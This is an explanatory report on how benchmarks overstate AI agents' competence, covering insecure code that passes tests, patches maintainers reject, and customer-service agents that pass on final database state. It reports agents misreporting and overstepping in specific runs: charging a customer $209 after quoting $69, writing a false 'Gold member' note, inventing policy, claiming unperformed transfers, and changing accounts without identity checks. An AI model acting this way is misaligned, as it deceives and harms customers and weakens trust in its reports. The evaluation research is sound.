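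### Code that works and can be attacked

Functional tests mostly use inputs that ordinary users would supply, rather than the unusual ones that attackers look for. Code can therefore pass every test and still let an attacker read private files or run commands on the server.

In *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (September 2026), Bai, Waseem and colleagues studied such cases by giving 150 Python tasks to seven agent frameworks, which are programs that organise a model's work into steps or divide it among several roles. All seven used GPT-4o-mini. In 85 tasks the agent had to write a secure version of insecure code, and in the other 65 it had to repair a known vulnerability that the prompt identified. The researchers excluded 20 runs without a valid result, which left 1,030 results to check.

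They checked each result at four levels. The first tests whether the code is valid Python, and the second whether it passes the available functional checks. At the third, a program called Bandit searches for known dangerous patterns. The fourth is a risk score that adds points for outside inputs and dangerous operations and subtracts points for safeguards. A score of 15 or more marks the code as suspect.

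In one task, a program built a system command from outside input, so an attacker could insert their own commands. The agent limited the length of the input and renamed some variables, but kept the dangerous call. The tests used harmless inputs and passed. Bandit flagged the call, and the risk score was also high, at 19.5 before smaller additions and deductions. Running a system command counts for 10 points, multiplied by 1.5 because outside input is present and by 1.3 because the agent was supposed to repair this weakness.

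252 results passed the first two levels and failed at least one of the others. The first author read them all and confirmed 170 as vulnerable, including 39 with a partial defence. The other 82 were false alarms, so a team relying only on the automatic security checks would have rejected many acceptable patches.

The confirmed failures fall into three kinds:

- **Omission** (82 cases): the agent left out a protection that the task required. Most often it kept a dangerous call that was already in the code.
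- **Introduction** (52 cases): the agent added a vulnerability that wasn't there before, for example by writing a secret key into the program. Frameworks that divide the work among several roles did this more often, partly because they also produced configuration files and other extras.
- **Inadequacy** (36 cases): the agent attempted a defence that an attacker could get round. One agent tried to keep users inside a folder by comparing file paths as plain text.

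The counts are better evidence of how agents fail than of how often they fail. The 1,030 results include some that failed the functional checks, so dividing 170 by 1,030 would not give a false-pass share. The researchers also chose later tasks partly to find more examples of particular failures, and they reviewed only results that the automatic checks had flagged. The 170 cases are not independent, because 107 of them come from 26 tasks on which three or more frameworks left the same weakness. A second researcher independently judged 35 cases and agreed with the first on 28.

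Models much stronger than GPT-4o-mini also write code that works but is insecure. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) gave six recent models 450 tasks built from 150 real vulnerabilities. The instructions described what the code should do without mentioning security. Hidden tests checked whether the code worked and then attacked the running program. The models passed the functional tests on 73.6% to 91.3% of tasks, but the best of them, Claude Fable 5, wrote code that was both functional and secure on only 25.1%.

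In one task, Kimi-K3 had to write an import service that reads uploaded files in YAML, a common format for structured data. It wrote 33 checks of its own, found and fixed a bug with damaged archives, and passed all 14 hidden functional tests. But it used a YAML reader that lets an uploaded file create arbitrary objects inside the program, and it failed all four security tests. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol chose the safe version of the same reader.

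A competent programmer should know to use the safe reader without being told, but that's harder to expect when the defence depends on a policy the instructions didn't contain, such as which data a reply may reveal. The models almost never passed those tasks. When the researchers added one sentence asking for secure code, the share of GPT-5.6-Sol's results that were both functional and secure rose from 24.7% to 46.2%, while its functional pass rate fell by only 1.5 points. So part of the gap comes from what the instructions left out, though more than half of its results still failed. These failure rates are a poor guide to ordinary code, because every task comes from a place where an earlier version of the code was vulnerable.

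### Tests that reject good patches

SWE-ABS retests only patches that have already passed, so it can only lower a score. If the original tests also reject good patches, the drop it measures is larger than the true gap.

Tests often reject good patches. OpenAI audited 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and 59.4% had serious flaws in the tests or the description. That is about 82 tasks, or 16% of the whole benchmark, without counting any flaws in the 362 tasks outside the audit.

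In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required a particular implementation detail. One issue was a request for pyreverse, a tool that draws diagrams of Python programs, to show the types that programmers had declared. The human fix included a function called `get_annotation`, and the tests import it by that name. That name does not appear in the issue, so a patch that does the same work in a function with a different name fails before the tests can check its behaviour.

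In another 18.8%, the tests checked for functions that the description left out. For example, one change to the mathematics library SymPy fixed three problems. The benchmark's description covers only one of them, but the tests cover all three, so models often fixed the described problem and still failed.

An over-strict test favors a model that has seen the answer, so passing one may be better evidence of memory than of skill. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible from the description alone. One required a parameter named `edit_only`, and the model's reasoning shows that it remembered the parameter from a later version of Django.

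OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026 and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor with 731 public tasks. It later audited SWE-Bench Pro too, in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, and withdrew the recommendation. The audit found four main kinds of flaw. Some tests enforce details that the prompt doesn't specify, and some prompts omit requirements that the tests enforce and nobody could reasonably infer. Other tests are so weak that incomplete fixes pass, and some prompts point towards the wrong behaviour.

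An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks based on the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts. OpenAI then reviewed these tasks in two ways. In the first, AI agents with access to the project's code examined each task several times. They could run the tests and check whether nearby code resolved an apparent ambiguity, and a researcher made the final decision. In the second, five experienced engineers reviewed each task, forming their own opinions from the prompt, the tests and the human fix before looking at the filter's analysis.

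The agent route found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the benchmark), and the engineers found 249 (34.1%). OpenAI's estimate of about 30% lies between the two. The engineers more often found several flaws in one task, and their categories overlapped with the agents' in 74% of cases. They differed most over weak tests, which the engineers chose as the main flaw in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks and the agents in 4.1%.

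Both routes covered only the 286 flagged tasks, so neither could find a flaw that the filter had missed. Weak tests are particularly easy to miss because they usually produce a pass. When Yu and colleagues applied SWE-ABS to 150 SWE-Bench Pro tasks, the new tests rejected at least one previously accepted patch on 97 of them (64.7%). OpenAI looked for broken tasks, whereas SWE-ABS needed only one rejected patch to count a task, so the two audits measure different things. SWE-ABS also sampled only tasks that some agent had passed, and the manual inspection that found 53 tasks with over-strict tests covered Verified, not Pro. The true share of tasks with weak tests could therefore be well above OpenAI's figure and well below 64.7%.

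*SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, supports the audit's finding about unfair tasks. It describes a separate review of the whole benchmark, which classed 15% to 24% of tasks as unsolvable because of ambiguity or narrow tests. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models had copied solutions from the projects' histories.

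The best models' scores on SWE-Bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. The higher score means about 587 tasks passed, but the agents counted only 531 sound tasks and the engineers 482. At least 56 of the passes, and perhaps more than 100, must therefore have come from broken tasks. On those tasks, the tests may have been weak, or the model may have guessed or remembered what the tests required.

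*Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) proposes that every leaderboard should come with an audit trail. The organisers would publish their audit results, the hidden requirements that the tests assume, and a second score for each model on a cleaned subset of the tasks. Removing tasks with unfair tests would prevent many false fails. False passes would remain in tasks that an auditor approved because the description was clear and the human fix passed, without running any wrong patches against the tests.

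## Code that passes its tests but that maintainers would not merge

Stronger tests catch more wrong patches, but they check only what a program does when it runs. The maintainers of an open-source project decide which changes to merge, and they also have to read the code and build on it later. They may turn down a working patch because it duplicates something the project already has, doesn't follow the project's conventions or lacks documentation.

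Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote such a patch for stdlib-js, a large JavaScript library. The task was to add a function that returns part of a string and counts an emoji as one character even when the computer stores it as several. The patch passed all 26 of the maintainers' tests. But it was wordier than the human version, checked its inputs needlessly, and added new code to count characters although the library already had a function for that. It also had too few tests of its own, inadequate documentation and formatting errors. METR estimated that a person would need 15 minutes to fix the patch.

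### METR's first comparison

The patch comes from an August 2025 METR study of 18 issues, 15 from stdlib-js and three from hypothesis, a Python testing library. The projects' developers had needed an average of 1.3 hours per issue. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, working in a simple agent program, passed the developers' tests 38% of the time, with a margin of error of 19 percentage points.

METR's researchers then reviewed one randomly chosen submission for each of 15 issues. Four of the submissions had passed the tests and 11 had failed. None was fit to merge as it stood.

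| Problem | Submissions that failed the tests (11) | Submissions that passed (4) |
|---|---|---|
| Core function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests of its own | 91% | 100% |
| Documentation missing or below standard | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting, style-check or type errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other quality problems, such as wordy or brittle code | 64% | 50% |

The documentation row leaves out two tasks that needed none. Every submission had at least three of the five problems.

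Both the formatting errors and the missing documentation count against the model. The instructions required the agent to run the project's style checks. They didn't mention documentation, but a competent programmer would have seen that the project documents its functions.

The passing submissions were still useful. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to make one mergeable, about a third of the time the original developers had spent on a whole task. The average for all 15 submissions was 42 minutes.

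Four passing submissions are too few to establish a rate. If half of all passing submissions were mergeable, a sample of four would contain no mergeable ones about one time in 16. The reviewers were also not the projects' maintainers, and both projects have unusually high standards.

### Four maintainers and 296 patches

For a larger study in March 2026, METR recruited four active maintainers from three SWE-bench Verified projects: two from scikit-learn, one from Sphinx and one from pytest. They reviewed 296 AI patches on 95 issues, about a fifth of the benchmark. The patches came from five models from mid-2024 to late 2025. For each patch, a maintainer either accepted it or requested changes, and gave the main reason for any rejection.

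METR did not tell the maintainers whether a person or a model had written a patch, because knowing can affect the verdict. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (Vanderose, 2026) examined proposed changes that maintainers had flagged as low-quality AI work. Most maintainers gave no reason, and the reasons given ranged from build failures to "looks AI to me". METR concedes that its reviewers could sometimes have guessed the source from the style, or recognised a human patch that was already in their project.

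The review differed from ordinary work in two other ways. The maintainers had no automatic checks because the patches applied to old versions of the projects. METR did tell them that the patches had passed a set of tests. METR also asked them to overlook missing tests, which favoured the models because all four passing submissions in the 2025 study had too few tests.

### Dividing by a human baseline

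Maintainers differ in strictness, so one may reject a patch that another would merge. To allow for this, METR mixed in 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged. The reviewers accepted 68% of them.

METR treats that 68% as a perfect score and counts any model patch that fails the tests as rejected. If the reviewers accept a model's patches on 34% of the tasks, the model's adjusted score is 34 ÷ 68, or 50%. The test scores need no adjustment because all the human patches pass the tests.

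Before the adjustment, the models' merge rate averaged 34.9 percentage points below their test score. After it, the gap was 24.2 points, with a standard error of 2.7. The two gaps imply that the models passed the tests on about 58% of tasks and that maintainers accepted their work on about 23%, or 33% after the adjustment. The false-pass share is then about 61% before the adjustment and 42% after it. METR describes the adjusted result as "roughly half".

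The division is exactly right if reviewers accept a share *s* of the patches that deserve merging and no others. When a share *t* of a model's patches deserve merging, reviewers accept *s* × *t* of all the model's patches, and dividing by *s* recovers *t*. For METR's data, this means assuming that all 47 human patches deserved merging, that reviewers wrongly reject good AI patches as often as good human ones, and that they accept no bad patches.

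Projects do merge some bad patches. *Merged, Not Measured* (September 2026) examined coding agents' fixes meant to make programs faster. Of 30 that projects had merged, 18 delivered the improvement by the paper's criterion, while nine brought no significant gain or made performance worse.

If reviewers also accept a share *f* of the patches that don't deserve merging, the total share they accept is *s* × *t* + *f* × (1 − *t*), so *t* = (accepted share − *f*) ÷ (*s* − *f*). METR's reviewers accepted about 39% of the AI patches that had passed the tests. If *f* is zero, 58% of the patches that passed deserved merging, but if *f* is 10%, only 51% did. Simply dividing the accepted share by *s* can therefore overstate how many patches deserved merging.

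The adjustment also assumes that rejecting a merged human patch is always a mistake. Some of those patches may have had real faults, and a project's standards may have risen since it merged them. In that case the adjusted score measures how close the models come to human work that a reviewer once accepted, not how many patches are good enough. To estimate how many AI patches its maintainers would send back, a project needs the unadjusted rate.

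The baseline is uncertain. With 47 patches, the true acceptance rate could plausibly lie between 54% and 80%, which would put the adjusted gap between about 16 and 29 points. METR's error bars don't include this uncertainty. A second measure, which depends less on the baseline, also shows a gap. The reviewers estimated how far each patch had got towards being mergeable, and rated about 85% of the human patches at 80% or more. When METR counted every patch rated 80% or more as a success, the models' unadjusted merge rate was still 23.8 points below their test score.

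METR also looked for false fails, which are valid patches that the tests reject. The maintainers reviewed 31 failed patches, covering 27 issues, and found a valid patch for only one issue (3.7%). At that rate, false fails would add less than 2 points to the unadjusted merge rate. But METR did not choose these patches at random, and 27 issues are too few to rule out a rate as high as 19%, which would add about 8 points. OpenAI's audit found many over-strict tests, which is a reason not to dismiss the higher figure. Even at 19%, most of the unadjusted gap would remain.

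### Why the maintainers said no

The reviewers sorted their rejections into poor code quality, damage to other code and failure to solve the issue. Only code quality involves requirements that are hard to test. Better tests can catch some of the wrong patches in the other two categories, so style can't explain the whole gap.

The reasons for rejection varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the reviewers also found more of its passing patches functionally wrong. Claude 4 Opus had an acceptance rate little better than 3.7 Sonnet's, although many more of its failures were due to code quality alone. Claude 4.5 Sonnet improved mainly on code quality. GPT-5 was substantially weaker on code quality than the Anthropic models.

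METR also converted the results into *time horizons*. A model's time horizon is the length of task at which it succeeds half the time, with length measured by how long a person would take.

| Model | Patches that passed the tests | Time horizon by tests | Time horizon by maintainers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30 | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 51 | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
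| Claude 4 Opus | 60 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 61 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 63 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

GPT-5 ranks second by the tests and joint last by the maintainers. That fits its weakness on quality, but the exact order is not very reliable, because SWE-bench gives task lengths only in broad ranges and METR had to extrapolate beyond most of the data. METR considers the large drop from the test results to the maintainers' results to be the robust finding.

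### Whether the gap is growing

The adjusted merge rate rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test score. The standard error is 5.5, so the difference is not significant at the 5% level. The difference falls to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, when METR leaves out GPT-5 and keeps only models that led the benchmark when they came out. For scikit-learn alone, the merge rate rose faster than the test score.

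Even if the gap were reliably widening, that would not show that the models' code was getting worse. If the adjusted acceptance rate for passing patches stayed at 58%, each 10-point rise in the test score would still widen the gap by about 4 points.

Joel Becker, one of the study's four researchers, expects such gaps to close quickly. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* reports his reasoning that when capabilities double every three to six months, even a tenfold shortfall does not last long. At that pace, a time horizon of 8 minutes, like Claude 4.5 Sonnet's, would reach 50 minutes in about eight to sixteen months. But this assumes that the time horizon judged by maintainers grows as fast as the one judged by tests, and METR's data are far too noisy to show whether it does.

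### One attempt and no feedback

METR says its results do not show a limit on what the models can do. Each agent had one attempt, whereas a human developer usually gets comments and revises the patch. The human patches in the baseline were finished work that a project had merged. METR thinks better instructions could probably resolve many of the quality problems.

Projects merge agents' patches much more often in everyday use. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) found that projects had merged 71.5% of 33,596 changes that agents had proposed on the code-sharing site GitHub. This is consistent with METR's lower rates, because people on GitHub choose which jobs to give an agent and can discard a poor attempt or ask for another before anyone else sees it. An unmerged change is also not necessarily a bad one. *Why Are AI Agent Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?* (2026)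 links non-merging to workflow and timing as well as to failing tests and incomplete fixes.

Maintainers also care about things outside the code. Roy (2026), in *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, surveyed 239 practitioners, who did not treat AI authorship alone as grounds for rejection. They wanted a change of limited scope, with reasons that fitted the project, from someone who would answer questions and take responsibility after the merge. A reviewer given only a patch can't assess most of that, so METR's merge decisions are also a partial check.

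### Newer models and written standards

FrontierCode, a benchmark from the company Cognition, tests newer models against maintainers' standards without having people review every patch. In *Introducing FrontierCode*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) describe how maintainers of 36 projects wrote down their requirements for 150 tasks, spending more than 40 hours on each task. Requirements that a patch must meet to be merged are called *blockers*, and a patch that fails any of them scores zero. The other patches get a weighted score that also reflects less important qualities such as readability.

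A program can check many of the requirements. Besides the usual tests, the scorer runs the project's style checks and can limit which files a patch may change. It can also run the agent's own tests on the unrepaired code, where they should fail, since a test that passes there can't detect the fault. A model judge assesses qualities such as readability and fit with the project's conventions.

In one task, the agent had to add a function called `LOG_WARNING` to a C++ program and use it for every warning. When a warning had several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 sent the first through the new function and the rest directly to the error output. Users see the same text either way, so a test of the program's output would pass. But if someone later redirects `LOG_WARNING`, the first line will go to one place and the rest to another. The maintainer required a fix before merging. That seems harsh for a fault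 with no present effect, although the maintainer would have to deal with it later.

On Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October with larger tasks and stricter criteria, Claude Opus 5.5 scores highest at 45.5%, followed by GPT-6 Astra at 42.8% and Grok 4.7 at 28.6%. Maintainers' standards therefore remain hard to meet, even for models much newer than those METR tested. However, the scores don't measure the gap between passing tests and being fit to merge, because a patch can get zero for wrong behaviour as well as for poor design. Cognition sells a coding agent, Devin, so it has an interest in how the field measures such products.

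The new version is also relevant to METR's human baseline. While preparing the tasks, reviewers often found unhandled edge cases in the solutions projects had merged, and one automated audit found a security hole. In 80% of tasks, the reference solution now differs from the merged one. METR's maintainers may therefore have been right to reject some of the 32% of human patches they turned down.

Miguel de Icaza, who maintains the terminal library SwiftTerm, has seen AI fixes to the project go from plainly wrong or superficial to roughly right over the past year. In *What Maintaining SwiftTerm Taught Me About AI Contributions* (2026), he estimates that AI plays some part in about 80% of the changes people propose. This is one maintainer's impression of one project, but it covers the period after the release of the newest model METR tested.

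### When agents maintain the code

Conventions and documentation exist largely to help whoever works on the code next. In its 2025 study, METR suggested that some of these standards could matter less for AI systems, which have more memorised knowledge, better short-term memory and lower labour costs than people. It thought this somewhat unlikely, because the standards seem useful to anyone as a project grows.

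The closest evidence is about fixes made after a merge. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) followed 6,774 merged changes by agents and compared them with human changes in the same projects. The odds that a change later needed a fix were 1.62 times as high for the agents' changes. The agent that wrote the original change also made 69.6% of those fixes, so agents already do much of the upkeep on their own code. But the comparison does not separate untidy code from incorrect code. A direct test would have agents make the same later changes to a tidy and an untidy version of one project, and measure the errors and time taken in each.

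## Agents that reach the right end state by breaking rules

When a customer-service agent cancels a flight or charges a card, the change takes effect at once, whereas a maintainer can send back an untidy patch before it does any harm. The customer also relies on what the agent says about the change. Checking only the final records doesn't show whether the customer agreed to the charge or whether the agent told the truth.

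### How τ-bench scores a conversation

In *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a language model plays the customer. It has private instructions about what the customer wants and will settle for, and it replies to the agent's messages. The agent has a written policy and tools for looking up and changing records. Grading compares the final database with a correct copy, and some tasks also require the agent to have told the customer particular facts.

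Comparing the final database with the expected one avoids many false fails, because two agents can ask their questions in different orders and still cancel the right booking. But Yao and colleagues acknowledge that a matching database isn't sufficient, since an agent can process the right return without first getting the confirmation the policy requires.

In one airline run, a customer asked Mistral-Large-3 to upgrade a basic economy ticket. The agent quoted a difference of $69 without looking up the price, and the customer agreed to pay it with a gift card. The agent then charged $209 and mentioned that figure only afterwards, so the customer had no chance to refuse. The run passed because $209 was the real price and an honest agent would have left the same records.

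Agents can make even more mistakes and still pass when the right response is to refuse, because the correct final database is then the one they started with. A customer asked Kimi-K2-Thinking to cancel a trip from Philadelphia to New York. It opened three of the customer's five reservations, mistook a trip from Newark to Orlando for the right one, and transferred the customer to a human. GPT-5 looked up a passenger who claimed to be a Gold member and found a regular membership, but still wrote "Gold member" in its note to the human taking over the call. Neither agent changed the database, so both passed.

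### Comparing data, rules, words and actions

These runs come from *Beyond Task Completion*, by Cao, Driouich and Thomas of the travel-technology company Amadeus. The paper's method, Procedure-Aware Evaluation, separates the data an agent read, the rules it was given, what it said and what it did, and checks them against one another. Four of its requirements come from these comparisons, and two more concern the customer's wishes and questions.

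| Requirement | What the judge checks | Example from a run that τ-bench accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Data faithfulness | Whether the agent's statements match the data it read | Kimi said that an 11 p.m. flight left at 5 p.m. |
| Policy faithfulness | Whether its statements about the rules match the policy | Kimi invented a 48-hour period for free cancellation |
| Policy compliance | Whether its actions follow the policy | Kimi sent a refund to a gift card without asking, after the customer's chosen method failed |
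| Execution consistency | Whether it did what it said | Mistral never made a transfer that the customer had accepted |
| Intent adherence | Whether it respected the customer's wishes | Mistral offered a transfer to a customer who had refused one |
| Question fulfilment | Whether it answered the customer's questions | GPT-5 transferred a customer without answering a question first |

A model judge, GPT-5, marks each requirement as met or broken. A run succeeds only if it passes the benchmark and meets all six requirements. Cao and colleagues left tone, account identity and the protection of personal data out of this criterion because every model had a perfect score on them.

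Three models each attempted every task four times, with GPT-4.1 playing the customer. The table gives the results, with the false-pass share calculated from the two success rates.

| Domain and model | Original success | Gated success | False-pass share | Passed all four trials, original | Passed all four trials, gated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail, GPT-5 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 27% | 0.58 | 0.24 |
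| Retail, Kimi-K2-Thinking | 0.61 | 0.27 | 56% | 0.31 | 0.04 |
| Retail, Mistral-Large-3 | 0.68 | 0.16 | 76% | 0.46 | 0.03 |
| Airline, GPT-5 | 0.60 | 0.44 | 27% | 0.44 | 0.18 |
| Airline, Kimi-K2-Thinking | 0.48 | 0.30 | 38% | 0.28 | 0.06 |
| Airline, Mistral-Large-3 | 0.40 | 0.09 | 78% | 0.18 | 0.02 |

In retail, Mistral leads Kimi by 7 points on the original score but trails it by 11 after the gate. This may be because, according to the judge, Mistral reported data faithfully in 59% of all its retail runs, including failures, and complied with the policy in 50%, compared with 91% and 73% for Kimi. GPT-5 comes first on both scores. In the airline domain, the gate doesn't change the ranking, although it removes more than three quarters of Mistral's successes.

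### How far to trust the flags

Cao and colleagues read all 131 airline runs that the benchmark had accepted and the judge had flagged. They confirmed a violation in 124, or 95%. The false alarms included a run where the judge mistook the agent's explicit refusal for an approval.

So the judge's flags are usually right. The review doesn't measure how many violations the judge missed, because it didn't cover the runs the judge had cleared. The judge cleared about 165 of the successful airline runs, including 88 by GPT-5. A separate spot check confirmed 89% of 150 verdicts, but it also covered only reported errors.

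This matters most for GPT-5, which graded its own runs. Reviewers confirmed about the same proportion of flags for all three models, so there is no sign that GPT-5 flagged the other models unfairly. But any leniency towards itself would show up in the 88 of its own runs that it cleared. Its lead is therefore less certain than the swap in rank between Kimi and Mistral, neither of which was the judge.

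The order of the models changed in retail, where nobody reviewed the flagged runs in the same way. But the judge would have to have made many errors for the original order to hold. If its flags were wrong equally often for both models, about 60% of them would have to be wrong before Mistral caught up with Kimi. If only Mistral's runs were wrongly flagged, about one in five of its flags would have to be wrong, four times the error rate in the airline runs. Missed violations could also restore the original order, but only if the judge had missed them in about 40% of the Kimi runs it cleared and in none of Mistral's.

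The size of the false-pass shares is harder to interpret, because the gate gives every violation equal weight. Kimi failed one run because it said basic economy tickets can't be modified and didn't mention that customers may upgrade the cabin. That counts as much as charging a customer three times the agreed amount. Cao and colleagues suggest weighting violations by risk, which would probably help a company decide whether to use an agent. Between 27% and 78% of successes contained some violation, but nobody has counted how many contained one that would have harmed a customer.

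Some of the problems came from the benchmark itself. In one task, a customer with a family emergency wants to cancel a ticket that can't be canceled under the policy. GPT-5 refused, said it couldn't change the flight or add insurance either, and offered a new booking for $186. The customer accepted, but the model playing the customer ended the conversation in the same message, so GPT-5 never had a turn to make the booking. The run passed because the database was unchanged. The run would have failed if GPT-5 had made the booking, even though the policy allowed it.

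Cao and colleagues blame the simulation for the missing booking, but they still count the run as a violation because GPT-5 had earlier tried to transfer the customer against her wishes. In a similar run with Mistral, the customer agreed to an upgrade in the same message that ended the conversation, yet they list the missing upgrade among the agent's faults. Mistral had also made other mistakes, such as quoting $1,197 as the total for three passengers when that was the price for each.

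Ambiguous policies can also make a reasonable agent look disobedient. *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (2026) identifies seven of the 50 airline tasks that have more than one defensible solution. A later version of the benchmark, τ³-bench, revised 29 airline tasks, including all seven, by changing the customers' instructions or the expected actions. It left the ambiguous policy wording as it was.

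### Violations that may not matter

Checking an agent against a longer list of rules finds more violations, including many that few customers would notice. *Willful Disobedience* (Sharma, Barke and Zorn, 2026) describes AgentPex, a tool that uses GPT-5 mini to extract rules from the agent's own instructions. For one airline task, it listed 68 rules about the agent's replies and 36 about the order of its steps. GPT-5 mini also predicts a plan for the task, and model judges then compare the transcript with each list and with the plan.

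AgentPex found at least one violation in 48 of the 58 runs (83%) in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, had a perfect score on τ²-bench. In one of these runs, a customer with seven reservations suspected that she had booked some by mistake. The agent found the conflicting flights, asked which to cancel and cancelled the two she chose. AgentPex flagged the agent for writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same message, which the instructions forbade. It also flagged the remark that her itinerary "now makes more sense", which broke a rule against subjective comments, and the agent's failure to look up the reservations again afterwards. The expected lookup came from a plan predicted by GPT-5 mini.

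Of the 723 violations recorded for Claude, 449 involved writing a message and calling a tool at the same time. GPT-4.1 did this 29 times and o4-mini never did. Claude also did arithmetic itself 11 times instead of using the calculator tool. In an example from Sharma and colleagues, it correctly added $248 and $259. They ask whether such a violation is a fault when the result is right, and warn that developers who receive an alert for every violation will stop reading the alerts.

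The same tool also found more serious violations, including seven instances in which o4-mini changed an account without the required identity check. A single count of runs with violations does not distinguish these from minor violations such as a polite aside.

Sharma and colleagues checked 13 reported violations by hand, all in the telecoms part of the benchmark, and found no false alarms. This suggests that AgentPex usually applies its rules correctly, though the sample is small. AgentPex can penalise one mistake under several rules, which lowers a run's overall score but doesn't affect the 83%, since a single violation is enough for a run to be counted.

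### Agents that obey prohibitions and leave work unfinished

Results from the software company Salesforce seem to point the other way. In *CRM-Agent-Bench*, Banerjee, Lan and Cao (2026) tested 16 systems on 555 tasks involving customer records, in areas such as payments, travel and technical support. Each task has its own list of checks, which may cover the tools the agent must call, the details and order of those calls, what the agent must tell the customer, and which records must change. For 165 of the tasks, the list also includes prohibitions. A program checks everything except the replies, which a model judges.

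The systems obeyed every prohibition in 2,408 of 2,640 runs on those 165 tasks, or 91.2%. They passed the full list in 1,764 runs, or 66.8%. In 644 of the 876 failures, the agent took no forbidden action but missed or mishandled something it was supposed to do.

Banerjee and colleagues also found a gap between what agents said and what they did. On tasks with requirements for the reply, the judge accepted 5,592 replies, and 650 of those runs (12%) failed another check. In 508 of the 650, the agent had left out a required operation or hadn't repeated it enough times. In one run, by contrast, Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed a checkout and correctly reported 155 loyalty points, but when the customer pressed for more details, it wrongly said that it had made up the transaction. It then repeated the whole checkout. The program caught the error because the points balance ended at 310.

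Differences in method could explain why violations look so rare here and so common in Procedure-Aware Evaluation. The 91.2% covers all runs, including those in which the agent did too little to break a rule. Nemotron Super 3 120B had the best record on prohibitions, at 95.2%, but ranked fourteenth overall. Cao and colleagues, by contrast, counted violations only among runs that the benchmark had accepted. The Salesforce test program also shows the agent only the tools for one part of the job at a time, so it may have been unable to take some forbidden actions.

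The kind of rule probably matters more. The prohibitions in CRM-Agent-Bench cover tool calls, the details supplied with them and changes to protected records. In τ²-bench, a forbidden change to the database usually makes the run fail, so few successful runs contain one. *Policy-Verified Self-Training* (2026) checked successful airline runs against encoded policy rules and found violations in 1 of 152 runs in one set and 10 of 189 in another. For a different model it cites 17 of 98. These rates are all well below the 27% to 78% that Cao and colleagues found in the airline domain when a judge also assessed what the agents said.

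CRM-Agent-Bench would miss many false statements because its judge is given the customer's instructions, the criteria for the reply and the agent's messages, but not the results of the tool calls. If an agent said a flight left at 5 p.m. when it actually left at 11 p.m., the judge couldn't detect the error unless one of the criteria gave the time. Agents also have fewer chances to fail, because the benchmark has only 304 prohibitions for its 165 tasks, or about two each, compared with the 104 rules on AgentPex's two airline lists.

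The prohibitions are stricter than a database check in one respect, because an attempt counts as a violation even if the system blocks it. GPT-5.5 twice tried to cancel another customer's appointment. The system refused both times and the records stayed the same, but the run still failed. But a program can enforce only the rules that someone has written down. In a replayed checkout, the agent took three payments of $55, the last after the customer had asked only for a receipt. The run passed the checks because they set no limit on the number of payments. A human auditor who didn't know the program's result rejected it.

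Newer models also do badly when the rules require them to say particular things, so better models alone probably don't explain the difference, although the Salesforce systems are mostly newer than those that Cao and colleagues tested. In *CXBench*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave seven models, including GPT-5.4 and GLM-5.1, 120 tasks in regulated services such as banking and insurance. In one task, a customer disputes a transaction, and the agent must say that the bank needs written confirmation and where to send it. The database record of the dispute is the same whether or not the customer hears this.

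The models reached the right outcome in 582 of 840 runs, but 466 of those 582 (80%) failed the checks on procedure. GPT-5.4 ranked fifth on outcomes alone and second when runs also had to follow the procedure to count as successes. The judge that checked procedure doesn't seem to have been too harsh. On 120 runs that an expert also marked, its published precision and recall imply that it passed 33 on procedure, while the expert passed only 27. But the researchers had used these runs to develop the judge, so it may agree with the expert less often on new ones.

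CXBench also shows how much such figures depend on the choice of rules. Normally the surrounding program submits a request once the customer has confirmed it. When GPT-5.4 had to submit requests itself, 0.8% of its runs passed on both outcome and procedure. Rescoring the same recordings without the checks on how an agent submits a request raised the pass rate to 18.3%.

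## How a second-pass check is built and where it errs

The people who write the list of requirements determine much of the result, as the rescoring of GPT-5.4's runs in CXBench showed. They also choose who or what checks each requirement and how many requirements an answer may miss, and those choices can change a score just as much.

### Writing the requirements

In *EverydayBench*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a check for 77 everyday tasks that have many acceptable results, such as comparing products or planning a trip. At least three people worked on each task and had to agree at every step. They wrote criteria for what the request asked for, then for what the user would reasonably expect without saying so. For example, someone moving from Florida to Minnesota would need advice on preparing for the cold. The writers tested these criteria, which average 7.6 per task, on good and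 bad sample results and revised them until valid alternatives passed and known faults lost points.

The criteria describe a good result without requiring a particular answer. In one task, the agent looks for a studio to rent and may recommend any one to three properties. Each property's monthly cost must be correct and within the user's limit, and the property's own listing must support the rent and the date.

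Requirements that the user didn't state are harder to write fairly. One user wanted a quick check of the market before buying a cabin near Asheville, North Carolina, to rent out for short stays. GPT-6 Sol lost points because it didn't check whether local rules allow short-term rentals. Few buyers would object to that requirement, since the purchase makes no sense if the rules forbid them. Another user asked for official wage figures for software developers. GPT-6.1 Sol lost points for not mentioning that the official category also includes software testers, a detail that a reasonable person might consider minor.

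### Surplus and missing requirements

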